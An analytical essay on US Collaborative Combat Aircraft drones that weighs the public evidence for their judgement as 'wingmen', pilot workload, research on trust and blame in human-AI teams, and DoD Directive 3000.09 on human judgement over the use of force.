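Student fighter pilots would be good recruits because there are more of them and because the word should affect them most. They have just learned "wingman" as a set of duties and have little experience of drones that might counter it. Experienced pilots have heard "loyal wingman" for years, and a briefing that avoids the phrase will not make them forget it. An experiment with them would measure the effect of one more repetition, which is probably smaller than the effect of the word itself. Describing an invented aircraft with an unfamiliar job would reduce this problem but not remove it.

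The cadets' results suggest adding a second comparison. Half of each group would also see the drone's true test record for each duty, including how seldom it reports a failed plan. If pilots who saw the record checked the drone equally often whichever word they heard, air forces could keep "wingman" and give pilots the record. Showing that the record cancels the word's effect would take considerably more pilots than showing that the effect exists.

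Each pilot should fly several sorties, with the drone making its errors at the same points for everyone. The word might make pilots check the drone less on the first sortie and have no effect by the fifth. It would then be a hazard mainly for newcomers, and perhaps for everyone again after a software update that changed where the drone goes wrong. Later sorties would also show whether pilots who had expected a colleague lose trust after the first bad mistake and keep overriding the drone's good decisions.

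## How much judgement the aircraft have shown

Nobody outside the programme can look up how well a CCA performs each of a wingman's duties. The Air Force and its suppliers have announced firsts, such as the first flight, the first missile and the first order from a fighter's cockpit. A first shows that something can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%.

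The people making the announcements also had reasons to be selective about details. The Air Force was asking Congress for money to buy the aircraft, and the software companies were competing to become the main supplier. The details they gave may be accurate, but they can't replace a count of successes and failures.

### Taking off and following orders

The YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 at a test site in California. The flight provided data on airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission system integration, according to the Air Force statement in ASDNews' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reported that General Atomics later said it had flown several of the aircraft, some with "push-button" take-offs and landings handled by the flight software.

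A human wingman has basic flying skills, such as take-off and landing, before joining a formation, and drones had them before 2025. In The War Zone's 2022 article *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, Major General R. Scott Jobe called automatic take-off and landing "a pretty simple behavior" and thought that drones could already plan routes and fuel well and keep some kinds of formation. Many of the later firsts were therefore new only for a particular aircraft.

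An aircraft can be called "autonomous" whether its behaviour is simple or requires judgement. In October 2026 another prototype, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, made a flight that Stassis (2026) called "fully autonomous" in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. A flight can be fully autonomous in the sense that nobody steers, even if engineers have fixed the whole route beforehand. A "semi-autonomous" aircraft that has to choose its own tactics between a pilot's orders may need much more judgement.

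Mission autonomy, the software that would have to supply that judgement, was publicly introduced on both prototypes in February 2026. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reports that the YFQ-42A used software from RTX Collins and the YFQ-44A used Shield AI's. According to a summary on Ground News, a news aggregator, the Collins software, Sidekick, followed commands from the ground for more than four hours. An Air Force colonel said in Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026) that the YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's software, Hivemind, on 24 February.

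Four hours of flight is fair evidence that the software runs stably and accepts orders. It is weaker evidence of how well the software carries them out, because neither the company nor the Air Force published how many orders there were, how hard they were, or how often someone had to correct the result. Collins described the tasks as "combat-relevant". Shield AI said its own test included mid-mission updates and "initial operational behaviors" (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). Changing a drone's orders in flight matters to a lead whose plans change, but "operational behaviors" could cover almost anything.

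The U.S. Air Force was mostly testing whether its software architecture worked on different companies' aircraft. *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the flights as proof that it did. They succeeded by that measure, whether or not the software showed any tactical judgement.

### The wrong turn

The most informative public account of a mistake comes from Greg Search, the test pilot who compared his job to a dog handler's. He wrote in War on the Rocks about the first live flight of a CCA under the autonomy core, the software that all versions of the aircraft share. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed, stay inside an area on a map, and work out for itself which way to turn.

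The aircraft made what Search called an inappropriate turn. He ordered it onto a heading the team had planned, because another unexpected turn might have led to a mid-air collision. The test team had an expert on call throughout, and Search was there to take over if necessary.

Search pointed out that a human or an ordinary autopilot would find the task easy. A human would use common sense, and an autopilot would follow rules that its engineers already knew. The agent had to find its own solution, so it could find a bad one. A pilot who had watched it fly level for an hour would have had little warning of this error.

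It would be unfair to judge today's software by that turn, because first flights are meant to expose such faults and the engineers may have fixed this one quickly. Search didn't give the cause or say how many turns the agent made correctly, so his account doesn't give an error rate. The incident does show that a machine may fail at a task that looks easy to the person supervising it, which is why he wants a manual that ranks tasks by how hard they are for the agent.

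Search's essay also shows that the public record is incomplete. He told the story several months after flying the tests, to argue for better manuals. Other test pilots may have made similar corrections without writing about them, and readers of the official announcements couldn't tell.

### The crash in April

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, destroying the aircraft but injuring nobody. According to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, General Atomics said a review had traced the cause to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flying. Its president, David Alexander, said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for this aircraft.

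If that account is right, the failure was in the flight software and has no bearing on how well the mission autonomy makes decisions. A pilot might still reasonably trust the drone less, because even excellent tactics are no use if it crashes on departure. The crash is a reason to be wary of this type of aircraft after a change to its autopilot, but it is a poor reason to doubt the same mission software on the other type.

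Russian forces reportedly destroyed one of their own S-70 combat drones in 2024. That would be an extreme case of people overriding an uncrewed aircraft, but without a reliable account of why it happened, the incident can't support a conclusion about the drone's software.

### Firing when a human decides

Both American prototypes have now fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A did so in July 2026. The YFQ-42A later fired one from its internal weapons bay, as *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December. Both aimed at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. Digital targets exist only as data, so the tests could show that the aircraft can accept a target, release a missile safely and keep flying, but they could not show a hit.

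The shot from the bay may also be mildly reassuring about the April crash, because releasing a missile changes the aircraft's weight and balance, which the autopilot had got wrong.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* emphasised that humans retained oversight of weapon release, but the summary doesn't specify what that oversight involved. The person might have chosen the target from several candidates with the raw sensor data on display, or approved the only one the software offered. These are very different tests of the machine, because a human who took two seconds to agree with the software's choice would have added little judgement.

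Search imagines agents that one day control a flight from engine start to landing, but he excludes target selection and weapon employment. An air force that reserves those decisions for people does not need to prove that the drone makes them well, so the missing evidence of judgement here is not a fault in the aircraft.

A human wingman who notices that the lead has mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy should speak up before firing, even if the lead has given the order. Testers could check whether a drone would do the same by giving it sensor data that shows an aircraft is friendly, ordering a simulated shot at that aircraft, and recording whether the drone fires, refuses or questions the order. Neither the Air Force nor the manufacturers have announced such a test.

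### Orders from an F-22, and drones flying together

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A. This came closest to the relationship that the word "wingman" describes, though the Air Force withheld the details. A few weeks later Shield AI claimed that its Hivemind software had carried out the pilot's orders, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

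A broad order leaves more for the drone to decide, but how much more depends on the order. "Patrol this block of sky" could start a stored racetrack pattern, while "Keep those two fighters off me" would make the drone judge which threat mattered more and when to stop. Both are high-level directives, but only the second requires much understanding of what the lead wants. Without the list of orders, outsiders can't tell which of the two the orders on the October flight more closely resembled.

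In the same statement, Shield AI said Hivemind had achieved another first on 26 October by enabling several CCAs to fly in formation and carry out tactics together against enemy aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and not by eye. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) credited the achievement to the company's software. Shield AI didn't specify how many aircraft took part or which models, according to *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, UA.News' summary of Defense News's coverage.

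This may be the most demanding test so far, because aircraft fighting at long range have to agree, while moving fast, on which of them attacks each target and which keeps tracking it. The company's account doesn't establish whether the drones worked this out for themselves as the fight developed or each flew its part of a rehearsed plan. Working it out themselves would show some of the teamwork that the National Academies distinguished from individual skill, whereas following a plan would show good timing.

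Removing one drone halfway through a test would be a simple way to tell whether a formation can adapt or is only following a script. Drones that could adapt would share out the missing aircraft's targets, while scripted ones would leave those targets uncovered. Success would show teamwork among drones, but the lead would still not know whether they would tell a human that the plan had changed.

Shield AI (2026) had made broader claims when it won a production contract in June. It said Hivemind can "respond to unexpected conditions" and work with piloted aircraft as part of a team. This claim matters most for judgement, but the company has published no figures for it. The contract is worded more cautiously and covers behaviours involving several aircraft "under human supervision". Shield AI also hopes that the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a sortie, update the software overnight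 and fly again the next day, in which case a test result could be out of date by the next flight.

None of these announcements describes what the aircraft did when an enemy, or a tester playing one, jammed its datalink. This omission matters more than most because a pilot who has lost contact can't correct a wrong turn as Search did. The Air Force has a good reason for secrecy, since an enemy would like to know exactly how a cut-off drone behaves, so the omission isn't evidence that the aircraft fail. But the public case for trusting them covers only flights with a working connection.

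### From test pilots to exercises

While the companies tested software, the Air Force began letting the people who might use the aircraft in war operate them. Its Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group that works out how to use CCAs, flew the YFQ-44A in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* described it as the first time operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, had independently controlled a CCA prototype. They started its autonomous taxi and take-off and gave it tasks in flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* said the sorties refined procedures for deploying and sustaining the aircraft.

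In July the unit moved to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Its airmen refuelled the aircraft, loaded inert missiles and launched the aircraft again, and the drones flew simulated scenarios near crewed aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Much of this tested the ground crew's work, which supports a basic kind of trust, since a squadron has to know that its aircraft will be ready to fly again the next day. It shows little about what the drones do when a fight goes wrong.

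Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which isn't part of the Air Force's own CCA programme, took part in a large exercise before the American prototypes did. It flew with F-35s, F-15EXs and other aircraft at Valiant Shield in the Pacific from 22 June to 1 July 2026. Boeing's president of defence, Steve Parker, said the company had "proven that it's combat capable", but the results reported in AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* were about deployment, sustainment and operating from dispersed bases.

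The American CCAs flew to an exercise called Emerald Flag in December. The Air Force confirmed on 3 December that they had left Creech, and flight trackers followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, put the distance at about 1,785 miles and noted that neither type can refuel in the air. The exercise had produced no public results by then.

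Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had explained in September that the drones would join older and newer crewed fighters in an attack on an enemy's air power, their first time doing so live. He expected it to be small, but thought building blocks like this were where "you get the intangibles like trust in the CCA". He put these lessons alongside technical ones, such as whether the button he pushes to say "target" works properly.

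Bartlett is probably right that pilots will learn to trust the drones, or not, by flying with them. Whether they end up with the right amount of trust depends on which situations the exercise includes. If the drones only meet situations their programmers expected, pilots could leave Florida with justified confidence in the button but no better idea of what happens when the plan fails.

### What independent reviewers have covered

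Outside reviewers could fill some of these gaps, but their public work has mostly covered other questions or earlier periods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covered 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) but did not assess CCA individually. Its general findings still suggest that buying quickly is risky. Of 40 programmes that entered one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology.

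The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. The report covers the year that ended in September 2025, so it does not assess the mission autonomy flights announced in February, the missile shots or the F-22's orders.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes background briefs for lawmakers and does not test aircraft. In January 2025, before any prototype had flown, its *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) listed what the drones might do, from air combat to electronic warfare, and reported that the Air Force viewed them as a "so-called 'loyal wingman'". By November, CRS saw Congress overseeing the programme more actively as questions about autonomy, funding and scale sharpened, according to IDGA, which organises defence conferences.

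One independent study, Sharp's *Ready Player None?* (2025), examined the whole programme for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. It concluded that making CCAs a reality would take difficult work "stretching far into the future". Sharp wanted the Air Force to begin with an honest account of what was required and where things stood. The aircraft have progressed a good deal since April 2025, so his judgement of their maturity is dated, but his request for an honest account still applies.

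The Air Force may already have the best evidence. Its Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which judges whether equipment works for the people who will use it, watched the July exercise at Creech. Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, who commands the center, said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* that testers could now gather data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". The Air Force has released none of the results from Creech. Pilots would learn more from even a summary count of orders given, orders carried out as intended and human interventions than from another milestone.

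### Too much to look at

A drone with modest judgement can still be a good partner if the pilot has time to supervise it, but fighter pilots have little time to spare. An F-16's head-up display shows about 20 pieces of information and its stick gives the thumb some 16 choices, according to a 2004 book quoted in Roza's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*. A pilot commanding drones must also track their positions, fuel, weapons and sensor readings, and judge whether they are doing the right thing.

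The Air Force has not worked out how pilots can control drones without being overloaded with data. At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He compared the ideal system to a phone, which is complex inside and simple to use (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The number of drones per pilot isn't settled either, and proposals have ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter.

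Engineers have worked most visibly on the cockpit interface. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA. Engineers can add a tablet to a jet quickly because they don't have to change its built-in displays. But the pilot has to look down at another screen and take a hand off the controls to touch it. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics executive admitted managing a tablet while flying and using weapons is very hard.

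In February 2026 the same two types of aircraft flew together again at Edwards, without the tablet-based setup. Government autonomy software and a pilot interface from Autonodyne ran on the F-22 itself. The pilot sent the drone on combat air patrols, changed its waypoints and set it against simulated threats. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reported a later test, which General Atomics announced in May, in which an F-35 teamed with an MQ-20.

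The trend is toward integration, which Penney argued for in 2022, but the change is incomplete. The surrogate flight that Lockheed Martin publicized in May still used a tablet, and Trevithick wrote in December that tablet-like devices had been the main focus to date. ExecutiveGov listed the units in the October flight with the YFQ-44A but not the interface the pilot used.

A better interface can let a pilot supervise more drones, but only up to a point. As a hypothetical example, suppose a pilot needs to look at each drone for four seconds in every 30. Three drones then take 40% of the pilot's time, and eight take 107%. If an integrated display cuts each look to two seconds, the figures fall to 20% and 53%. Eight drones would then fit within the pilot's time, but no pilot in a fight could give up half of their attention.

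Looking less often would save more time. If the pilot looked at each drone for two seconds every two minutes, eight drones would take only 13% of the pilot's time. That is safe only if the drones notice and report their own trouble between looks, as a human wingman does. There is less evidence that drones can do this than for any other wingman duty, and a smoother screen wouldn't give them that ability.

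Cropsey wants software to gather data from every available sensor and turn it into an intuitive decision for the person choosing what to shoot. A display that gives one clear answer is easier to read, but it may hide disagreement between sensors that would have made the pilot hesitate. Scielzo and Lin's participants could open each drone's readings when a combined score looked suspicious. A pilot under attack may not have time to do that, in which case what the software leaves out would affect the decision.

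### Duty by duty

The table compares the seven duties of a human wingman with the public evidence up to 3 December 2026, and lists firing a missile in a separate row. "Shown" means the Air Force or a company has reported the aircraft doing something close to the human duty in flight. "Partly shown" means the tests covered only some of the duty, or the published details leave out the hard part. "Not shown" means there is no public demonstration, though the aircraft may do better in secret tests.

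The drones do best when the lead makes the decisions and they respond. A wingman also has to volunteer information the lead hasn't asked for or doesn't want to hear, and there is no evidence on whether the drones can do this.

| Duty | Public evidence | What the aircraft have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep position | Shown | Several CCAs flew in formation, by Shield AI's account | Performance in cloud, in hard manoeuvres and under jamming |
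| Watch for threats | Partly shown | Drones practised tactics against distant aircraft | Whether a drone spots an attacker its lead has missed |
| Communicate | Partly shown | A YFQ-44A received orders from an F-22 in flight | What the drone reports back without a request |
| Carry out the lead's intent | Partly shown | A YFQ-44A turned broad orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat | The orders themselves, the success rate and any sign of anticipation |
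| Fire when a human decides | Partly shown | Both prototypes fired missiles at digital targets | A real target, and how much the human knew and decided |
| Judge when a plan has failed | Not shown | No public test | Detection of failures nobody briefed, and the rate of false alarms |
| Speak up | Not shown | No public test | Whether a drone questions an unclear or mistaken order |
| Accept risk for the lead | Not shown | No public test | Whether a drone can protect its lead without endangering other friendly aircraft |

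## Who answers for a wingman that can be sacrificed

A human wingman accepts extra risk for his lead, a duty that no public test of a CCA has covered. In return, the rules protect him, for example by letting him refuse a role that would get him shot down. He also answers for what he does. If he fires at an airliner because he didn't check his target, he can face a court martial, and his lead's order may not excuse him.

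None of this applies to a CCA. Nobody can punish it, and because it is meant to be attritable, nobody owes it protection. Calling it a wingman might blur responsibility by suggesting that someone else shares the blame. It might also strengthen responsibility, since flight leads are used to answering for the people they command.

### Pilots who saw themselves as parents

*The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers had set topics but could follow up on what a pilot raised. The researchers then looked for themes in the answers.

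The pilots saw themselves as something like parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and might not trust it any less if it did something unethical. But once they felt the machine had matured, an unethical act would probably lower their trust. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve.

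Lopez and colleagues point to a duality in the pilots' answers, which describe the drone both as an infant that cannot be held morally responsible and as an advanced machine whose decisions may be too complex to follow. A human wingman is responsible for his own acts from his first flight and can explain them in the debriefing. In the pilots' picture, the drone would go from being too young to blame to being too complicated to understand, without ever reaching the stage at which a human wingman spends most of his career.

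An owner answers for a machine because he controls it, and he can scrap it when it stops being useful. A parent instead shapes a child's character and hopes the child will outgrow supervision. CCA pilots would have little of a parent's influence, because a software company trains the drone and may change it overnight. They could feel responsible for behaviour they had no part in forming.

Wood claims that his handler approach gives people "clear and traceable lines of responsibility" and so avoids "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine does harm and nobody seems fairly to blame. But those lines seem clear only to the extent that the handler took part in the training. A pilot who helped to train the software has more to answer for than one who received a new version that morning.

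The pilots' patience with a young machine could also be a form of overtrust. Children tend to improve as they grow, but software improves only if somebody changes it, and the change may introduce new errors. A strike too close to civilians in a drone's first month is evidence about the drone, however new it is. It is also not obvious when a drone has matured, so two pilots in one squadron could reasonably disagree about whether to forgive the same aircraft.

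Experiments with simulated AI teammates suggest that trust may fall sooner than the pilots expected. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, two people worked with a supposed AI played by a person helping the researchers. Its unethical acts over three missions affected nearly every measure of trust. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, which shares some researchers with the pilot interviews, a simulated teammate committed ethical violations and then apologised or denied them. Participants trusted it less, and neither response repaired the damage. They still trusted it to do its tasks, which broadly fits Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust and moral trust. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, describes a similar loss of trust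 in simulated military decisions when an AI harmed civilians.

The pilots could still be right, because the people in the experiments met a finished teammate, while the pilots were imagining one they would help train. But the pilots were predicting their own reactions two years before the first CCA prototype flew. Fourteen interviews can show that some pilots think of a drone as a child, but they can't reliably show how many do. The failed apologies also suggest that pilots would give little weight to a drone's promise to do better without proof that it had improved.

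### Taking the blame for a machine

The pilots' sense of responsibility has a parallel in experiments on bank lending. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people from an online panel. Participants read about an employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then blamed the pair for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without indicating which of them had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score put more of it on the employee.

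In every version, people put more responsibility on the human when the partner was an AI. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers varied.

| Study | People | Whose share they rated | Human partner | AI partner | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another employee's | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
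| 2, minor harm | | Another employee's | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| 4, own view | 601 in both versions | Their own | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |
| 4, observer's view | | Another employee's | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |

(The paper gives two figures for the AI partner under serious harm, 64.59 and 65.59. The study's other statistics fit the lower one.)

The effect is moderate, and individual answers varied widely. In the third study, the standard deviation was 15 points among people with a human partner and 24 among those with an AI. If the second group's answers followed a bell curve, about 36% of them would still have assigned themselves less than half of the responsibility. A squadron could contain some pilots who blame themselves for everything a drone does and others who mostly blame the software.

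Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as following instructions within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the human's share of the blame. But participants rated autonomy after assigning blame, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. Neither feeling threatened by AI nor beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had explained the effect.

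If this explanation is right, the name could affect blame in ways that neither its critics nor its defenders have emphasised. "Wingman" suggests a pilot with judgement, which may make the drone seem more autonomous and shift blame away from the lead, but it also suggests a junior. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people blamed human-like agents less when the agents ranked lower, and trusted them more. On that evidence, the word might leave the lead with more of the blame and too much trust in the drone. This is conjecture, because the loan studies compared an AI with a human, not two names for the same AI.

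The tasks were also civilian and imaginary, and the researchers had not preregistered their predictions. A loan officer who couldn't tell who made the mistake is in a different position from a pilot who gave the drone an order. People who accept blame after a mistake may not have checked more carefully beforehand. A pilot might feel responsible for a drone and still be too busy to check what it was doing.

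### What the American rules require

Legal and official responsibility doesn't depend on how a pilot feels. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

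The rules depend heavily on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can stop it. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. If a pilot ordered a CCA to attack the four fighters to the north, it would be semi-autonomous even if its software decided when to fire. If the pilot ordered it to attack any fighter of that model, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

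Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. One of the exceptions covers supervised systems that choose objects as targets when defending crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. A CCA that shot down missiles heading for its lead might qualify. Protecting the lead, the most "loyal" thing a wingman does, may therefore be the job in which the policy most readily lets software pick the target.

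In tests so far the Air Force has kept weapon release with a human. When a CCA does fire in war, the directive gives duties to several groups of people and none to the machine:

- Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.
- The armed services must test the weapon realistically, certify that its operators have been trained, and teach operators and commanders the limits of its autonomy.
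- The commanders of US forces in each region or function must use it only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which its personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". If a pilot approves a target that the software has wrongly labelled as hostile, investigators could ask whether the pilot took enough care, whether the display showed that the label was uncertain, whether the service had tested the software in such conditions, and whether a commander had sent the drone on a mission it wasn't approved for. The directive doesn't rank these failures or specify who should be punished, but calling the drone a wingman would not transfer any of the pilot's responsibility to it.

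One of the policy's requirements resembles a wingman's duty to judge when a plan has failed, though it is narrower. A weapon must stop or ask the operator for further input if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended. An armed CCA therefore needs at least some of that judgment to meet the policy, but the public tests have not shown it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as ambiguous as it was in the 2012 version. The ambiguity matters for a busy pilot, because a design can allow judgement without leaving time for it. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical drone that rapidly gives its pilot a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat, which the pilot might not notice in the rush.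 He would have selected the target, as the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires, and he would be answerable for a judgement he had barely had time to make.

The policy may be about to change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so.

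If the doctrine's forecast came true for CCAs, pilots would answer less for the orders they gave and more for the actions they failed to stop. That responsibility is harder to meet, because the pilot has to notice the mistake in time.

### Hesitating to spend a loyal aircraft

The word "loyal" creates a different moral problem because loyalty between people is usually mutual, so a pilot who thinks of a drone as loyal may feel that he owes it something. Attritable aircraft are useful partly because a commander can send them where he wouldn't send a person. A pilot who felt obligated to the drone might hold it back and take the risk himself, and the Air Force would lose that benefit.

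This argument is mostly conjecture. Its best-known support comes from soldiers who work closely with bomb disposal robots, including one Wood cites who ran under fire to recover a robot. That soldier could see and touch his robot, while a CCA pilot may never see the drone. The 14 interviewed pilots' idea of parenthood supports the argument somewhat, since parents don't treat their children as expendable. But the pilots described responsibility for the machine's conduct, which a pilot could feel without any affection for the machine.

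A good objection is that flight leads already send human wingmen into danger, often people they know and like. Caring about a subordinate doesn't stop an officer from risking him when the mission is worth it, so even a pilot who fully accepted the comparison to a human wingman might sacrifice a drone when necessary.

A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how strong a pilot's attachment to a drone would have to be to change his decision. Suppose a fighter and its pilot are worth 50 drones, which is a crude way to value a life. If the pilot sends a drone to attack a radar, there is a 40% chance of losing it, so the expected loss is 0.4 drones. If he goes instead, there is a 5% chance of losing both fighter and pilot, so the expected loss is equivalent to 2.5 drones. He would have to value the drone at more than six times its worth before choosing to go himself.

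Now suppose the drone is damaged and flying home. Escorting it would raise its chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 0.2 drones, but add a 0.5% chance of losing the fighter, an expected loss of 0.25 drones. The pilot should leave it. If he valued the drone at one and a half times its worth, the gain would seem to be 0.3 and he would stay. Mild attachment is therefore unlikely to change big decisions, but it could lead a pilot to take many small risks for a machine.

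Wood's proposal to keep the same software with its handler would help if pilots became attached to the program, but not if they became attached to the airframe.

Being expendable may also let a drone act more ethically than a human wingman. A person who is unsure whether an approaching aircraft is hostile may fire to save his own life, while a drone could hold fire and move closer, at the risk of being shot down. A pilot who felt obliged to protect the drone might let it shoot sooner. The directive partly permits this, because another of its exceptions lets supervised systems choose objects as targets to defend uncrewed vehicles.

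Researchers could look for hesitation by giving pilots a series of such choices in a simulator and counting how often they kept the drone back when the risks favoured sending it. They would also have to ask why, because a pilot may be reluctant to lose a drone out of fondness for it or because it is carrying missiles he expects to need soon.
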